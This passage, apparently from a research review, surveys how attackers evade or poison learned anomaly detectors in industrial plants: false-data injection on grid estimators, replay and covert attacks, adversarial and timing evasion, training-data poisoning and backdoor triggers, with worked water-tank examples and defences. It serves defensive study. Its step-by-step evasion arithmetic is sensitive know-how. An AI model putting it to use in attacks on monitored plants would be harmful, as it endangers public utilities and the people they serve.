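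Timing explains much of the failure. In one SWaT attack, the operators raised the reading of a chemical sensor, which caused part of the plant to shut down. The detector gave an alarm more than 100 seconds later, after many other signals had changed in response. A very early alarm is also a problem, because most of the data the model is examining still come from normal operation.

The attribution methods ranked the manipulated signal much higher when Fung and colleagues gave them data that began exactly when the attack did. With the best method, the signal's average position for the convolutional network improved from the top 25% of signals to the top 11%. That method did about as well on attacks that the detector had missed. An operator facing a live alarm does not know when the attack began, but an investigator who has worked it out from historian data could use these methods afterwards.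 Averaging several methods gave the best results overall. On/off devices such as valves and pumps, which attackers often target, remained difficult.

The team also surveyed seven people who work with industrial control systems, four of whom had used learned detectors. Three complained of false alarms, which one called "wild goose chases". On average, respondents rated the usefulness of a list of ten suspect signals at 1.6 out of 5 if it omits the right one 40% of the time, and at 4.3 if it omits the right one 5% of the time. Seven people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the ratings suggest that operators find a list useful only if it nearly always includes the right signal.

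### Basic measures or monitoring?

As mentioned earlier, Dragos estimates that fewer than 10% of OT networks have any security monitoring, and the share with a learned detector must be smaller still. Nobody seems to have published how many attacks a learned detector caught, and how many false alarms it raised, over a year or more in a working plant.

The closest thing to a field result comes from Dragos's annual report for 2025. SecurityBrief's *OT cyber threats shift from spying to disruption in 2025* (2026) reports Dragos's finding that ransomware hit 3,300 industrial organisations that year and that the attackers spent an average of 42 days in OT environments. Rob Lee, Dragos's head, said that organisations with better monitoring responded faster. His claim is plausible, but Dragos sells monitoring, and companies that pay for it probably also have more security staff and better backups.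 The claim also covers monitoring in general, much of which does not use machine learning.

Many specialists would spend money on basic measures before detectors. Disconnecting exposed controllers from the internet would have stopped most of the recent attacks on water systems without anyone having to interpret an alarm. A small utility with no night staff would gain little from a detector that raises eight false alarms a day, or even from a perfect one if the attack came at night.

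Supporters of monitoring reply that some weaknesses have no fix. According to SecurityBrief, Dragos found that 26% of the security advisories it examined for industrial equipment in 2025 had no patch or other remedy from the supplier. A plant can still isolate such equipment, but isolation does not stop an intruder who logs in with a genuine password, as the attackers did in Ukraine in 2015. Dragos has seen a group it calls Sylvanite steal login credentials from American electricity and water utilities and pass its access to a second group, Voltzite. Voltzite then collected configuration files and alarm data and studied what could make a process shut down. Firewalls and passwords let such intruders through, so defenders can detect them only by what they do once inside.

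The two sides are partly talking about different attackers. Basic measures work best against crude attacks, and monitoring matters more against patient intruders, who are fewer but could do much more harm. It is hard to say how much extra protection learned detectors give against patient intruders, because researchers have mostly tested them on the final stage of an attack. Kampourakis and colleagues found that only 8.4% of their datasets follow an intrusion from its early stages through to the disruption of a process. There is therefore least evidence about the weeks or months before any damage, when an alarm would be most valuable.

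A small waterworks with an exposed controller seems clearly better off disconnecting it before adding a learned detector. A larger plant that has already disconnected its controllers, and has staff to investigate alarms, has a better case for a detector. It could run the detector silently for a few months and count the alarms, which would give it a better estimate of the false-alarm rate than any published score.

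## How can an attacker hide from a learned detector?

A detector monitors a plant only through the data it receives. An attacker who alters those data while interfering with the process can sometimes keep the detector's score below the alarm threshold. Researchers call this evasion. It leaves the trained model unchanged, unlike poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the data the model learns from. Evasion is older than learned detectors, because hand-written checks have the same weakness.

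### False data in a power grid

Grid operators cannot measure every quantity they need, so they use a program called a state estimator, which infers the condition of the whole grid from a limited set of meters. Its simplest version assumes

z = Hx + e

Here *z* is the list of meter readings, *x* is the unknown state of the grid, *H* is a table of numbers describing how the state determines each reading, and *e* is the measurement error. The program finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, then checks the residuals, z − Hx̂. A faulty meter's reading is inconsistent with the others, which makes some residuals large.

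In 2009 Liu, Ning and Reiter showed how to get past this check. The attacker chooses an error *c* to introduce into the estimate and adds a = Hc to the readings. The best fit is now x̂ + c, and the residuals are

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is exactly what they were before. Suppose two meters should read *x* and 2*x*, and they report 10 and 20. The estimate is 10. If the attacker raises only the first reading, to 13, the best fit is 10.6, and residuals of 2.4 and −1.2 reveal the change. If the attacker raises the readings to 13 and 26, the estimate is 13 and both residuals are zero.

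To do this, the attacker has to know *H*, which means knowing how the lines connect and their electrical properties, and has to control every meter whose reading must change. In a grid with *m* meters and *n* unknowns, controlling any *m* − *n* + 1 meters is enough, because the other *n* − 1 meters put only *n* − 1 conditions on the *n* numbers in *c*. By the same reasoning, the defender can prevent any such attack by securing *n* well-chosen meters. In the example, securing either meter would be enough.

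### Replay and covert attacks

In a replay attack, the attacker records readings during normal operation and later sends them in place of the real ones, as an older version of Stuxnet did with its 21-second loop. At the tank, an attacker could replay yesterday's water level and pump state while keeping the pump on, and the residuals would stay small while the water rose. This takes no knowledge of the process, but the attacker has to replace every signal that would show the change. Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, compare it to replaying old footage from a street camera, which anyone can expose by checking whether the weather and daylight in it match the real conditions. The attacker also risks detection when the replay starts and ends, since the recorded level may not match the real one.

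A covert attack uses a model of the plant instead of a recording. The attacker sits between the controller and the process, adds an extra command, calculates how the plant will respond, and subtracts that response from the readings. The controller and the detector then receive the readings they would have received without the extra command. Mattos and colleagues worked out what happens if the attacker's model is slightly wrong. If it predicts 95% of the true response, the other 5% remains in the readings. An attacker who shifted the fluoride concentration by 20% would change the reading by about 1%, which ordinary sensor noise might hide.

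Mattos and colleagues simulated 10,201 such attacks on the dosing process and found that detection generally became more likely as the shift grew or the attacker's model got worse. PASAD, the statistical method mentioned earlier, detected these attacks more consistently than a cumulative sum did. The simulated plant was simple and linear, while a real attacker would also have to cope with changing flows and several interacting processes.

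### A stealthy attack on the tank

The tank's detector predicts each level from the last reported one and keeps a cumulative sum, S, with an allowance of 0.02 m per sample. An attacker who knows this can make every residual −0.02 m by reporting a rise of 0.03 m every ten seconds instead of the true 0.05 m while the pump is on, and a fall of 0.07 m instead of 0.05 m while it is off. S stays at zero, and the gap between the real and reported levels grows by 0.02 m with each sample.

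Suppose the attack begins with the pump on and 0.6 m of water in the tank, as with the frozen sensor. The controller and the detector both receive one false reading every ten seconds.

| Time | Reported level | Real level | Gap | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.60 m | 0.60 m | 0 m | The attack begins |
| 70 s | 0.81 m | 0.95 m | 0.14 m | The controller stops the pump |
| 120 s | 0.46 m | 0.70 m | 0.24 m | The controller restarts the pump |
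| 180 s | 0.64 m | 1.00 m | 0.36 m | The water reaches the float switch |
| 200 s | 0.70 m | 1.10 m | 0.40 m | Without the switch, the tank overflows |

On the first fill, the water stops 0.05 m short of the float switch. On the second, it reaches the switch, and if the switch fails, the water spills over the rim 20 seconds later. Freezing the reading would have flooded the floor in 100 seconds but set off the alarm after 40. Avoiding the alarm delays this attacker by 100 seconds. The float switch works against both attacks because it responds to the water itself.

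An allowance of 0.01 m would catch this attack after 110 seconds. It would also cause false alarms when the pump switched at certain moments, and an attacker who knew the new value could halve the error in each reading and attack more slowly. A detector that examines longer sequences would do better, because the false level rises so slowly that the pump's first run lasts 90 seconds, including the 20 seconds before the attack, instead of the usual 60. To hide the longer run, the attacker would also have to falsify the pump's state and the readings of any flow meter on the inlet pipe.

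### Experiments on learned detectors

An attacker with a copy of a neural network detector can use a program to find false readings that the detector won't flag, which few people could do by hand for a network with 50 inputs. Training adjusts the model's parameters, but this program keeps them fixed and changes the readings in small steps that lower the detector's score. Researchers call an attacker with a full copy of the detector a white-box attacker, and one without it a black-box attacker.

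The main experiments on attacking industrial detectors date from 2019 to 2021 and used models typical of that period. In an early one, *Adversarial Machine Learning Beyond the Image Domain* (2019), Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues took a SWaT attack meant to overfill a tank and hid it from an LSTM detector. They assumed the attacker had perfect knowledge of both the detector and the plant. As soon as they stopped falsifying the data, the signals jumped back to their true values and the detector's score rose sharply.

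In *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019) tried to hide every SWaT attack that their LSTM could detect. When the LSTM monitored 12 sensors, it detected 24 of 34 attacks. They hid 23 of those by falsifying 2.87 sensors on average, which cut the share of attacks detected from 71% to 3%. When the detector also monitored pumps and valves, 26 signals in all, they hid 27 of the 29 attacks it had detected, using 3.74 signals on average. In their simplest method, the attacker sends the detector's prediction back to it as the next sensor reading, which makes that sensor's residual zero. The few failures came from sensor noise that the attacker could not predict. Replaying earlier readings required falsifying more than ten signals on average and failed to hide six attacks.

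This attacker had an important advantage because the false readings went only to the detector, while the controller still received the real ones. Zizzo and colleagues mention an earlier study of an autoencoder in which the same false readings had to both fool the detector and carry out the attack on the controller. Even with a full copy of the detector and perfect knowledge of what the plant would do next, the researchers found no effective attack. At the tank, a single false reading did both, but the detector there is far simpler than an autoencoder trained on a whole plant.

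*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) compares attackers with different amounts of knowledge and access. The detector was an autoencoder, tested on a simulated water network with 43 signals and on WADI with 82. The white-box attacker tested changes on a copy of the detector. The black-box attacker only eavesdropped on normal traffic and used it to train a separate autoencoder, which turned abnormal readings into normal-looking ones. The altered readings had to make physical sense, so if a pump was off, its speed had to read zero. The table shows the detector's recall when the attacker controlled every signal and when they controlled only those connected to one PLC.

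| Attack | Simulated network, all signals | Simulated network, one PLC | WADI, all signals | WADI, one PLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Replay | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| White-box | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Black-box | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.36 |

Replay can expose an attacker who controls only some of the signals, because the replayed readings contradict the real ones. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails if the attacker controls less than 95% of the signals, but their figures only partly support this. In the simulated network, replaying selected signals made detection more likely until the attacker replayed 40 of the 43, but replaying all the signals connected to one PLC lowered recall to 0.36. On WADI, a white-box attacker who could choose the most useful signals needed only four of the 82 to reduce recall to 0.12.

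The black-box results are more worrying for a plant that keeps its detector secret. The same false readings also worked against an LSTM and a convolutional network, and 16 hours of eavesdropped data were enough to cut recall on WADI to 0.24. The team then tried both methods live on the WADI testbed, simulating the changes to the sensor values. The detector caught four of the five manipulations when they were not concealed and none when they were.

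Much cruder false readings can deceive some detectors. Erba and Tippenhauer simply replaced each sensor's readings during an attack with its long-term average. Against three published detectors, these constant values cut recall from 0.63 to 0.06, from 0.47 to almost zero and from 0.28 to zero. A person watching the screen would notice that nothing was moving. But one of the detectors relied largely on rules about what should follow an event, and a plant that appears to be standing still never triggers them. (Erba and Tippenhauer had to rebuild two of the detectors from their published descriptions, so the originals may be harder to fool.)

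A fourth detector still caught every attack. It compared readings from three sensors with each other and with their own values 100 samples later. Only replaying all three sensors defeated it; replaying two left recall at 0.77. When the researchers removed either kind of comparison, constant readings reduced recall to zero.

Plants often have simple rules alongside any learned detector. SWaT has 23 such rules, one of which requires the inlet valve to be open within 12 seconds once the first tank's level falls to 500 mm. *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on an LSTM detector and these rules together. The white-box attacker altered sensor readings by 10% and falsified the states of valves and pumps, which cut the LSTM's accuracy from 89% to 29%, but the rules caught 88% of the altered data.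 The attacker then tried different combinations of valve and pump states until the data passed the rules. The LSTM's accuracy on this data was still only 40%.

The drop in accuracy overstates how well the attacks were hidden, because most of it comes from false alarms, which the attacker caused by also altering normal data. Precision fell from 0.96 to 0.12, but recall fell only from 0.86 to 0.84, or to 0.76 in the version that passed the rules. Altering only the sensor readings, by 1%, hid attacks much better and cut recall to 0.53. A flood of false alarms could also help an attacker by teaching operators to ignore the detector, but operators would notice the flood itself. Jia and colleagues did not test whether their altered data could be part of an attack that damages the plant.

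Newer detectors score higher on SWaT than the ones in these experiments, but this is weak evidence that they are harder to evade. According to Kravchik and Shabtai, the attackers in SWaT's recordings usually did not try to hide the effects of their attacks.

### Changing only the timing

An attacker may be able to deceive a detector that monitors network traffic by changing the timing of messages, without falsifying any readings. Such detectors usually sort messages into short time windows and calculate figures for each window, such as the number of messages and the average gap between them. Suppose the windows last two seconds, and an attacker sends six messages in the last half-second of one window. If the attacker delays three of them by half a second, those three fall into the next window, and neither window looks as busy as the first would have with all six.

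*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, October 2026) tested this idea on 14 types of attack from two collections of industrial network traffic. The attacker has no copy of the detector, never tests anything against it, and controls only the timing of their own messages. When messages were shifted by up to one second, a neural network missed 96% of the windows of traffic it had previously caught in a slow denial-of-service attack, and 41% in a ransomware attack. For scanning and password attacks, it missed about 1% or less. Some of the missed windows were ones that the shifts had emptied completely, which left the detector nothing to classify.

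An earlier timing attack, TANTRA (2022), evaded detection almost every time, but the attacker first had to record the network's normal traffic and train a model on it. The new attack works less often but needs far less preparation.

Retiming messages works best with larger shifts, but these are also easier to notice. On one type of attack, a check for clock drift missed 92% of the traffic when shifts were at most a tenth of a second, but only 34% when they could reach one second. Retiming also does not hide the messages' physical effects, so a detector that predicts the water level would be unaffected.

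### Possible defences

Adversarial training adds altered attack records to the training data, labelled as attacks. *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Cybersecurity Defences in Industrial Control Systems* (Anthi, Williams and colleagues, 2020) tested it on two classifiers for a small laboratory power system, a random forest and a single decision tree. The attacker had the data but no copy of the classifiers, and used a separate neural network to alter the records. With the alteration settings that hurt each classifier most, the random forest caught 56% of the altered attack records and the decision tree caught 45%. Some other settings made the attacks easier to recognise.

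Retraining on a fifth of the altered records improved the random forest at every setting, but clearly improved the decision tree at only about 30% of settings. The experiment is weak evidence about a working plant, because before retraining both classifiers flagged more than half of the normal records, which nobody had altered.

The main weakness of adversarial training is that the defender has to guess what the attacker will do. Jia and colleagues trained extra models to recognise altered SWaT data. These were almost perfect on alterations like those in their training data, but a model trained on 10% changes to the sensors did no better than chance on 1% changes. Models trained on the smallest changes generalised better to large ones. Erba and colleagues add that the method does not suit detectors trained only on normal data, since the defender has no attack records to alter. In 2025, Hu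 and colleagues used repeated rounds of simulated attacks, which reduce the guesswork but don't remove it.

An ensemble combines several models, so the attacker has to get past all of them, or at least a majority. The random forest, itself an ensemble, benefited more from retraining than the single tree. But models trained on the same data tend to miss the same attacks. When Zizzo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of their 12-sensor LSTM, 18 of the 23 hidden attacks stayed hidden from it, and with all 26 signals, 15 of 27 did. Combining different kinds of check looks more promising, since SWaT's rules caught most of the alterations that Jia and colleagues had designed to fool the LSTM alone. This combination helps most if the attacker cannot find out in advance what will pass. The attacker in Jia and colleagues' study could test each combination of pump and valve states against the rules,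 but an intruder in a real plant could probably do so only by risking an alarm.

Randomised checks work well against replay. The controller makes a small change at an unpredictable moment, and the detector looks for the plant's response. At the tank, the controller could stop the pump for ten seconds in the middle of a fill. Recorded readings would still rise by 0.05 m when the model predicts a fall of 0.05 m, giving a residual of 0.10 m. This would not expose an attacker who sees the pump stop and calculates the response, as in a covert attack or the stealthy run of the tank. Stopping the pump also adds wear, and few engineers would want random changes in a chemical reactor. The defender could instead vary the detector's allowance, which doesn't disturb the process. A careful attacker would then always have to stay within the smallest allowance, so the attack would be slower but still possible.

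Signatures deal with false readings more directly, because an altered message no longer has a valid signature. Each message also needs a time stamp or counter, or the attacker could replay an old reading with its signature. Erba and colleagues accept that fully authenticated sensors would eventually stop attacks like theirs on the plant network, though they would also make normal operation harder. They also point out that an attacker could break into the historian or the computer that runs the detector and change the data there. A signature also doesn't protect against someone who interferes with the sensor itself, for instance with infrared light.

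A plant can sign its signals in stages. A second sensor on the tank's level that the attacker could not falsify would expose the stealthy attack early, because the two readings would differ by 0.06 m after 30 seconds. The power-grid result also supports securing a small set of well-chosen meters first. The choice of signals matters because four of WADI's 82 were enough for a white-box attacker.

### Does the intruder need to hide?

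Except for the timing attack, every attack in this section requires an intruder who can already rewrite readings on their way to the controller or the detector. Someone with that much access could often do the damage without hiding. If the process is as fast as the tank or a generator, the damage can happen before anyone responds to the alarm. The alarm then mostly helps the people who investigate afterwards, so an attacker gains little by avoiding it.

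Hiding helps an attacker more when the harm takes time, as with a wrong fluoride dose or Stuxnet's speed changes, because an early alarm could cut the attack short. The attacker may also have to deceive the operators. Readings that get past a model can still look strange to a person who knows the plant, and the constant readings would.

There seems to be no public record of an attacker using these methods against a learned detector in a working plant. This is unsurprising, because few plants have one and simpler methods, such as disabling alarms or locking operators out, still succeed. Evasion may be getting technically easier, though. Attackers already use AI to write scripts for particular controllers, and similar tools could help them write evasion software. They would still need data from the plant and control of the right signals.

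A detector makes an attack harder even if an expert could evade it. The attacker has to control several signals instead of one, learn how the plant behaves, and often work more slowly. This takes time inside the network, where other monitoring might catch them. Unsophisticated attackers will seldom make that effort, but patient, well-funded ones might.

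## How can an attacker corrupt what a detector learns?

A detector treats whatever resembles its training data as normal. An attacker who can alter those data may therefore be able to make a later attack look normal. This is called poisoning, and it usually takes more patience than evasion. Engineers can do similar damage by accident if they train a detector on data that include an unnoticed attack.

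### From the sensor to the alarm threshold

A reading passes through several steps before a detector learns from it, and different people have access at each one.

| Step | What could go wrong | Who could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | False readings enter the record as real ones | Anyone who can tamper with the sensor or its cable |
| Historian | Someone edits or deletes stored readings | An intruder on the plant network, or an employee |
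| Export | Someone merges the wrong files, or time stamps slip | An engineer by mistake, or an intruder on the engineer's computer |
| Labelling | Records of an attack stay marked as normal | Operators who missed the attack, or an insider |
| Training | Someone adds records to the training data | The supplier or contractor who trains the model |
| Threshold setting | The threshold ends up too high | Anyone who can alter the data used to set it, or the setting itself |

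Ozbek and colleagues describe several of these routes and point out that an attacker can corrupt stored data without disturbing the running plant. An operator watching the tank would notice nothing if someone edited last month's rows in the historian.

The sensor may be the easiest point for an attacker to reach. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) considers a plant whose sensors are spread over a large area while the controller is in a guarded building. Spare sensors protect against faults but do much less against an attacker, because they are in the same place as the main ones and usually come from the same supplier.

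Altered data can affect a detector in four main ways:

- Contamination: attack records end up among data that engineers believe to be normal.
- Slow poisoning: the attacker feeds small errors to a detector that keeps retraining, until it accepts a large one.
- Corrupted thresholds: the model still predicts well, but the altered data make the alarm limits too wide.
- Backdoors: the model learns to treat a pattern chosen by the attacker as normal, whatever else is happening.

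### Three false readings at the tank

Suppose the tank's detector retrains every Sunday. The program sets the allowance *d* to 0.01 m more than the largest residual of the past week, leaving out samples in which the pump switched. Ripples on the water normally produce residuals of up to 0.01 m, so *d* is 0.02 m.

An attacker who controls the level sensor reports one reading that is 0.02 m too high. The residual is 0.02 m for that reading and −0.02 m for the next, which is correct. Neither exceeds *d*, so S does not rise. But on Sunday *d* becomes 0.03 m, so the attacker can use a slightly larger error the following week.

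| Week | *d* during the week | Largest false residual | *d* after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 m | 0.02 m | 0.03 m |
| 2 | 0.03 m | 0.03 m | 0.04 m |
| 3 | 0.04 m | 0.04 m | 0.05 m |

In the fourth week the attacker freezes the sensor with the pump on. The residual is −0.05 m, as it was before the poisoning, but S is now max(0, 0 + 0.05 − 0.05) = 0 after every sample, so the detector never raises the alarm that the original raised after 40 seconds. The float switch still prevents an overflow, but if the attacker freezes the reading while the pump is off, the tank now runs dry without an alarm.

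This detector is unusually easy to poison because its rule depends on one extreme reading, and few engineers would choose such a rule. Poisoning a neural network takes more work.

### Detectors that keep retraining

The 2021 study by Kravchik and colleagues was the first to poison a neural network that monitors a physical process and retrains on new data. Their attacker knew everything about the detector, an autoencoder, but controlled only one sensor. The controller received the same false readings as the detector. The detector retrained only on data that had raised no alarm, so each stretch of poisoned readings had to get past the current version of the detector.

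Researchers have tried two methods of poisoning a detector's training data so that it misses a planned attack. In the simpler one, the attacker moves a stretch of normal readings halfway towards the planned attack. If this raises an alarm, the attacker tries a smaller step. Otherwise the detector retrains on the altered readings, and the next step starts from there. In the other method, the attacker works backwards through the training calculation to find which change to the altered readings would most reduce the detector's error on the planned attack.

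The targets were seven SWaT attacks that falsify the water level in a tank. When the autoencoder examined two consecutive samples at a time, the simpler method taught it to accept all seven attacks, using one to 11 stretches of false data. With 30 samples at a time, the simpler method succeeded on six attacks and needed five to 39 stretches. The more mathematical method did no better overall on SWaT.

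Each stretch has to cover at least one full cycle of the signal, so 39 of them require a lot of tampering. On artificial signals, the poison was often several times larger than the original training set. Over such a long period, an operator might notice the tampering, or ordinary changes in the plant might undo its effect. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), the first version of this work, concluded that such detectors were more robust to poisoning than those used for malware or images, but the 2021 version claims only "a certain inherent robustness".

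The SWaT test also left out the plant's reaction, because the researchers altered a finished recording. In a working plant, the controller responds to each false reading, and the resulting changes in other signals may expose the attacker. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) addressed this by using the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant.

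The reaction made poisoning much harder. The attacker needed two more models, one to predict how the other signals would respond and one to predict whether the plant would shut itself down. The attacker typically added poison only when the predicted chance of a shutdown was below 40%, and launched the final attack only when that chance was above 80%. With this preparation, all four attacks succeeded after 4 to 11 stretches of poison.

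In one of the four attacks, the attacker overstated the flow out of a vessel for almost three hours, and the controller partly closed a valve to compensate. When the true reading returned, the valve opened and sent so much liquid into the next vessel that the plant shut down. This attack caused 349 alerts without poisoning and 71 with it, all of them immediately before the shutdown. With poisoning, the other three attacks caused no alerts.

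These results probably overstate what an attacker could do at a real plant. The researchers could try attacks on a simulator as often as they liked, and for one attack the shutdown model drew on more than 19,000 test cases. An intruder who experimented like that on a live plant would soon be discovered. Poisoning also made the simulated plant shut down more readily, so a real attacker might trigger the shutdown too early.

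Knowing the type of detector also matters. In 70 tests on artificial signals, poison designed for an autoencoder never hid the attack from a convolutional network, although it reduced that network's residuals. The false readings that Erba and colleagues used for evasion carried over between types of detector much better.

### Attack records mistaken for normal ones

Contamination needs no such skill, and no attacker need intend it. Ozbek and colleagues measured its effect on eleven detectors that learn only from normal SWaT data. They corrupted the training data in three ways:

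- Random injection added randomly chosen attack records, as if they were normal.
- Similarity-targeted injection added the attack records closest to the average normal record.
- Feature noise slightly altered some of the normal records.

The corruption amounted to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the normal training data. At 1%, random injection adds about 2,770 attack records, or 46 minutes' worth. The table shows each detector's scores after clean training and its F1 under the most harmful of the twelve combinations.

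| Detector | F1, clean training | Attack records missed, clean training | F1, worst contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.88 | 20% | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.88 | 14% | 0.22 |
| Angle-based detection | 0.87 | 20% | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | 0.87 | 20% | 0.57 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 23% | 0.20 |
| One-class SVM | 0.81 | 29% | 0.75 |
| PCA | 0.81 | 31% | 0.77 |
| Histograms | 0.77 | 34% | 0.76 |
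| Cluster-based outlier factor | 0.75 | 39% | 0.57 |
| Isolation forest | 0.73 | 42% | 0.73 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | 0.73 | 32% | 0.60 |

The five detectors with the best clean scores lost the most. Random injection of 1% cut the F1 of k-nearest neighbours from 0.85 to 0.34, angle-based detection from 0.87 to 0.31, the local outlier factor from 0.88 to 0.40 and the LSTM autoencoder from 0.88 to 0.44. The first three missed more than about 70% of attack records in at least one test. The fifth, the plain autoencoder, declined gradually and reached its lowest performance at 10% random injection.

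K-nearest neighbours, angle-based detection and the local outlier factor all score a record by comparing it with the training records closest to it. If a few records from an attack get into the training data, other records from the same attack have close neighbours and look normal. PCA, histograms and isolation forests summarise the whole training set, so a small number of bad records changes them very little.

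Similarity-targeted injection was often milder at low budgets, but it was severe for the neighbour-based detectors at a 10% budget. Feature noise had almost no effect on any detector. However, Ozbek and colleagues tested only one noise level, and random noise is a poor substitute for a sensor that someone has deliberately biased in one direction.

The contamination came from the same attacks that the detectors had to find. At 1% contamination, the full training pool contained about one in 20 seconds of SWaT's attacks. This overlap probably exaggerates the failure of the neighbour-based detectors, since a new kind of attack would have fewer close matches in the training data. The experiment best represents a plant that suffers the same attack twice and misses it the first time.

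Other features of the experiment make the results too optimistic. Ozbek and colleagues set every threshold on uncontaminated validation data with correct labels, including for the attacks. A plant that had overlooked an attack in its training data could easily have overlooked one in its validation data too. The researchers also did not design any poison to defeat a particular detector. PCA's good result therefore does not prove that it would resist a deliberate attack, and they cite a 2009 study by Rubinstein and colleagues in which poisoning distorted PCA-based detectors. They also note that they used a single dataset and tuned some detectors far more thoroughly than others.

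### Thresholds learned from dishonest meters

Some electricity customers tamper with their meters to lower their bills. A utility that trains a detector on real consumption data may include these false readings, which can corrupt the detector's thresholds. *Mitigating Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on CPS Anomaly Detection* (Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee, 2025) cites an audit that found organised tampering in several countries.

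One detector calculates a single figure each day from the consumption of 200 houses, and learns upper and lower thresholds for how far that figure may stray from its usual range. In one simulation, 30% of the meters reported too little consumption for a month of the training period. The lower threshold fell, as expected, but the upper threshold also rose, so the detector became less sensitive in both directions.

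The attacker in this case doesn't need to know anything about the detector. A thief who only wants a smaller bill can make later thefts, including other people's, harder to detect.

### Backdoors

An attacker who poisons a detector's training data slowly must know in advance what the sensors will report during the planned attack, which usually requires an accurate simulation of the plant. *Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Walita, Erba and colleagues, 2023) describes a backdoor attack that avoids this requirement. The attacker is an insider or supplier who can alter the training data and later falsify some of the data sent to the detector.

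They used the simulated water network on which Erba and colleagues had tested evasion. Its twelve pumps and valves can each be on or off, giving 4,096 combinations, but only 88 occurred in normal operation. The attacker picks one of the unused combinations as a trigger and writes it into between 2% and 20% of the training records, alongside genuine sensor readings. The autoencoder learns that this combination is normal. During a later attack, the attacker reports the same combination to the detector.

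With the best triggers, the detector's average recall over 14 attacks fell from 0.58 to 0.19. It missed two attacks completely but detected two others almost as well as before. An attacker who controlled only the devices connected to one PLC reduced average recall only to 0.52. The 0.19 is also a best case for the attacker. On a separate set of attack records, the strongest backdoor cut recall to 0.30 in the best run, but only to between 0.44 and 0.55 when the researchers repeated the training with ten different random choices.

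Walita and colleagues stress that the backdoor barely affected the detector's accuracy on ordinary test data, which fell from 93.6% to 91.9%. But recall, which matters more here, fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on the same data. A customer who bought only the finished detector might not notice the drop, because they would have no clean version to compare it with.

Engineers could block this backdoor with a simple rule that raises an alarm for any combination of pumps and valves the plant doesn't use. They would have to list the combinations it does use from the plant's design or from data the attacker never touched. A trigger made of ordinary-looking sensor readings would get past the rule, but Walita and colleagues found that sensor triggers hid attacks less well.

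### The retraining dilemma

Slow poisoning works only on detectors that retrain, but detectors need to retrain because plants change. Kravchik and colleagues cite an experiment in which a detector trained on the older of two recordings from the same testbed was useless on the newer one. If the tank's detector had never retrained, the town's extra water use would have set off repeated false alarms, and operators would probably have switched it off.

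Retraining a detector only on data that raised no alarm can exclude legitimate data and let in false data. The detector would never learn about the town's extra water use, which raised alarms, but it would train on all three false readings in the poisoning example, which raised none.

Retraining less often slows the attacker. With the same rule and yearly retraining, raising *d* to 0.05 m would take three years instead of three weeks, but the detector would be up to a year out of date. Whatever the schedule, telling a legitimate change from a false one requires information from another source, such as a second sensor, a work order or a person inspecting the tank.

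### Defences

Data provenance is a record of where each reading came from and who has changed it since. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* proposes it as a defence against poisoning. If sensors signed their readings and the signatures stayed with the data, engineers could detect edits in the historian or the export. Signatures do not expose tampering with the sensor itself, but once engineers discovered it, they could use the provenance record to remove all of that sensor's readings and retrain the detector.

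A frozen reference model is a copy of the detector that engineers trained on carefully checked data and never update. It would gradually produce more false alarms if it ran permanently, but it is useful for testing each new version. Engineers can play a recording of the frozen-sensor attack to both models. The original raises an alarm after 40 seconds and the poisoned version raises none, which is a good reason to reject the poisoned version. Engineers should compare each new version with the original as well as with last week's, because each weekly change may look harmless on its own. This method only tests for attacks that someone has thought to record.

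An even simpler defence is to set fixed limits on what retraining may change. If engineers capped *d* at 0.03 m, the frozen sensor would still trigger an alarm after 60 seconds, 20 seconds before the water reached the float switch. Similarly, the last layer of the autoencoder in the 2021 study could not produce values beyond twice the normal range, so no amount of poisoning could teach it to accept arbitrary readings.

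Some changes to the detector make it harder to poison. Kravchik and colleagues found that a lower threshold or longer sequences forced the attacker to use more poison. Longer sequences reduced the average F1 on SWaT only slightly, from 0.85 to about 0.83. The team also ran two autoencoders in parallel, one with short sequences and one with long, and let either raise the alarm. On artificial signals, the interpolation method took eight stretches of poison to defeat the short-sequence autoencoder, five to defeat the long-sequence one and 62 to defeat both. In *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, Bhargava argues that risk analysis should include estimating the minimum number of poison samples an attacker needs.

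Robust statistics limit how much a few extreme values can influence training. At the tank, the program could set *d* from the 99th percentile of the residuals instead of the largest. A week has about 60,000 samples, and about 50,000 remain after excluding those in which the pump switched, so an attacker would have to falsify about 500 residuals instead of one or two. Someone who controls the sensor can do that, but a wobble that happens hundreds of times a week is easier to spot.

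Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee apply the same idea to how their detector learns its thresholds. Ordinary fitting squares each error, so large errors dominate. The Huber loss grows only in proportion to an error once it passes a cut-off, and the Cauchy loss grows more slowly still. With a cut-off of 1, an error of 10 counts as 50 under squared loss (half the square), 9.5 under Huber and about 2.3 under Cauchy. They derive Huber as the best choice for weak poisoning and Cauchy for strong poisoning. The derivation relies on error distributions fitted to their own simulated attacks. A utility would also rarely know how strong the poisoning was when choosing between them.

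Robust methods can also discard information that the detector needs. Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee (2024) warn in *On the Role of Re-Descending M-estimators in Resilient Anomaly Detection* that some of these methods overcompensate and produce more false alarms when nobody has poisoned the data. Since most training data are probably clean, a plant could deal with extra false alarms for years without any benefit.

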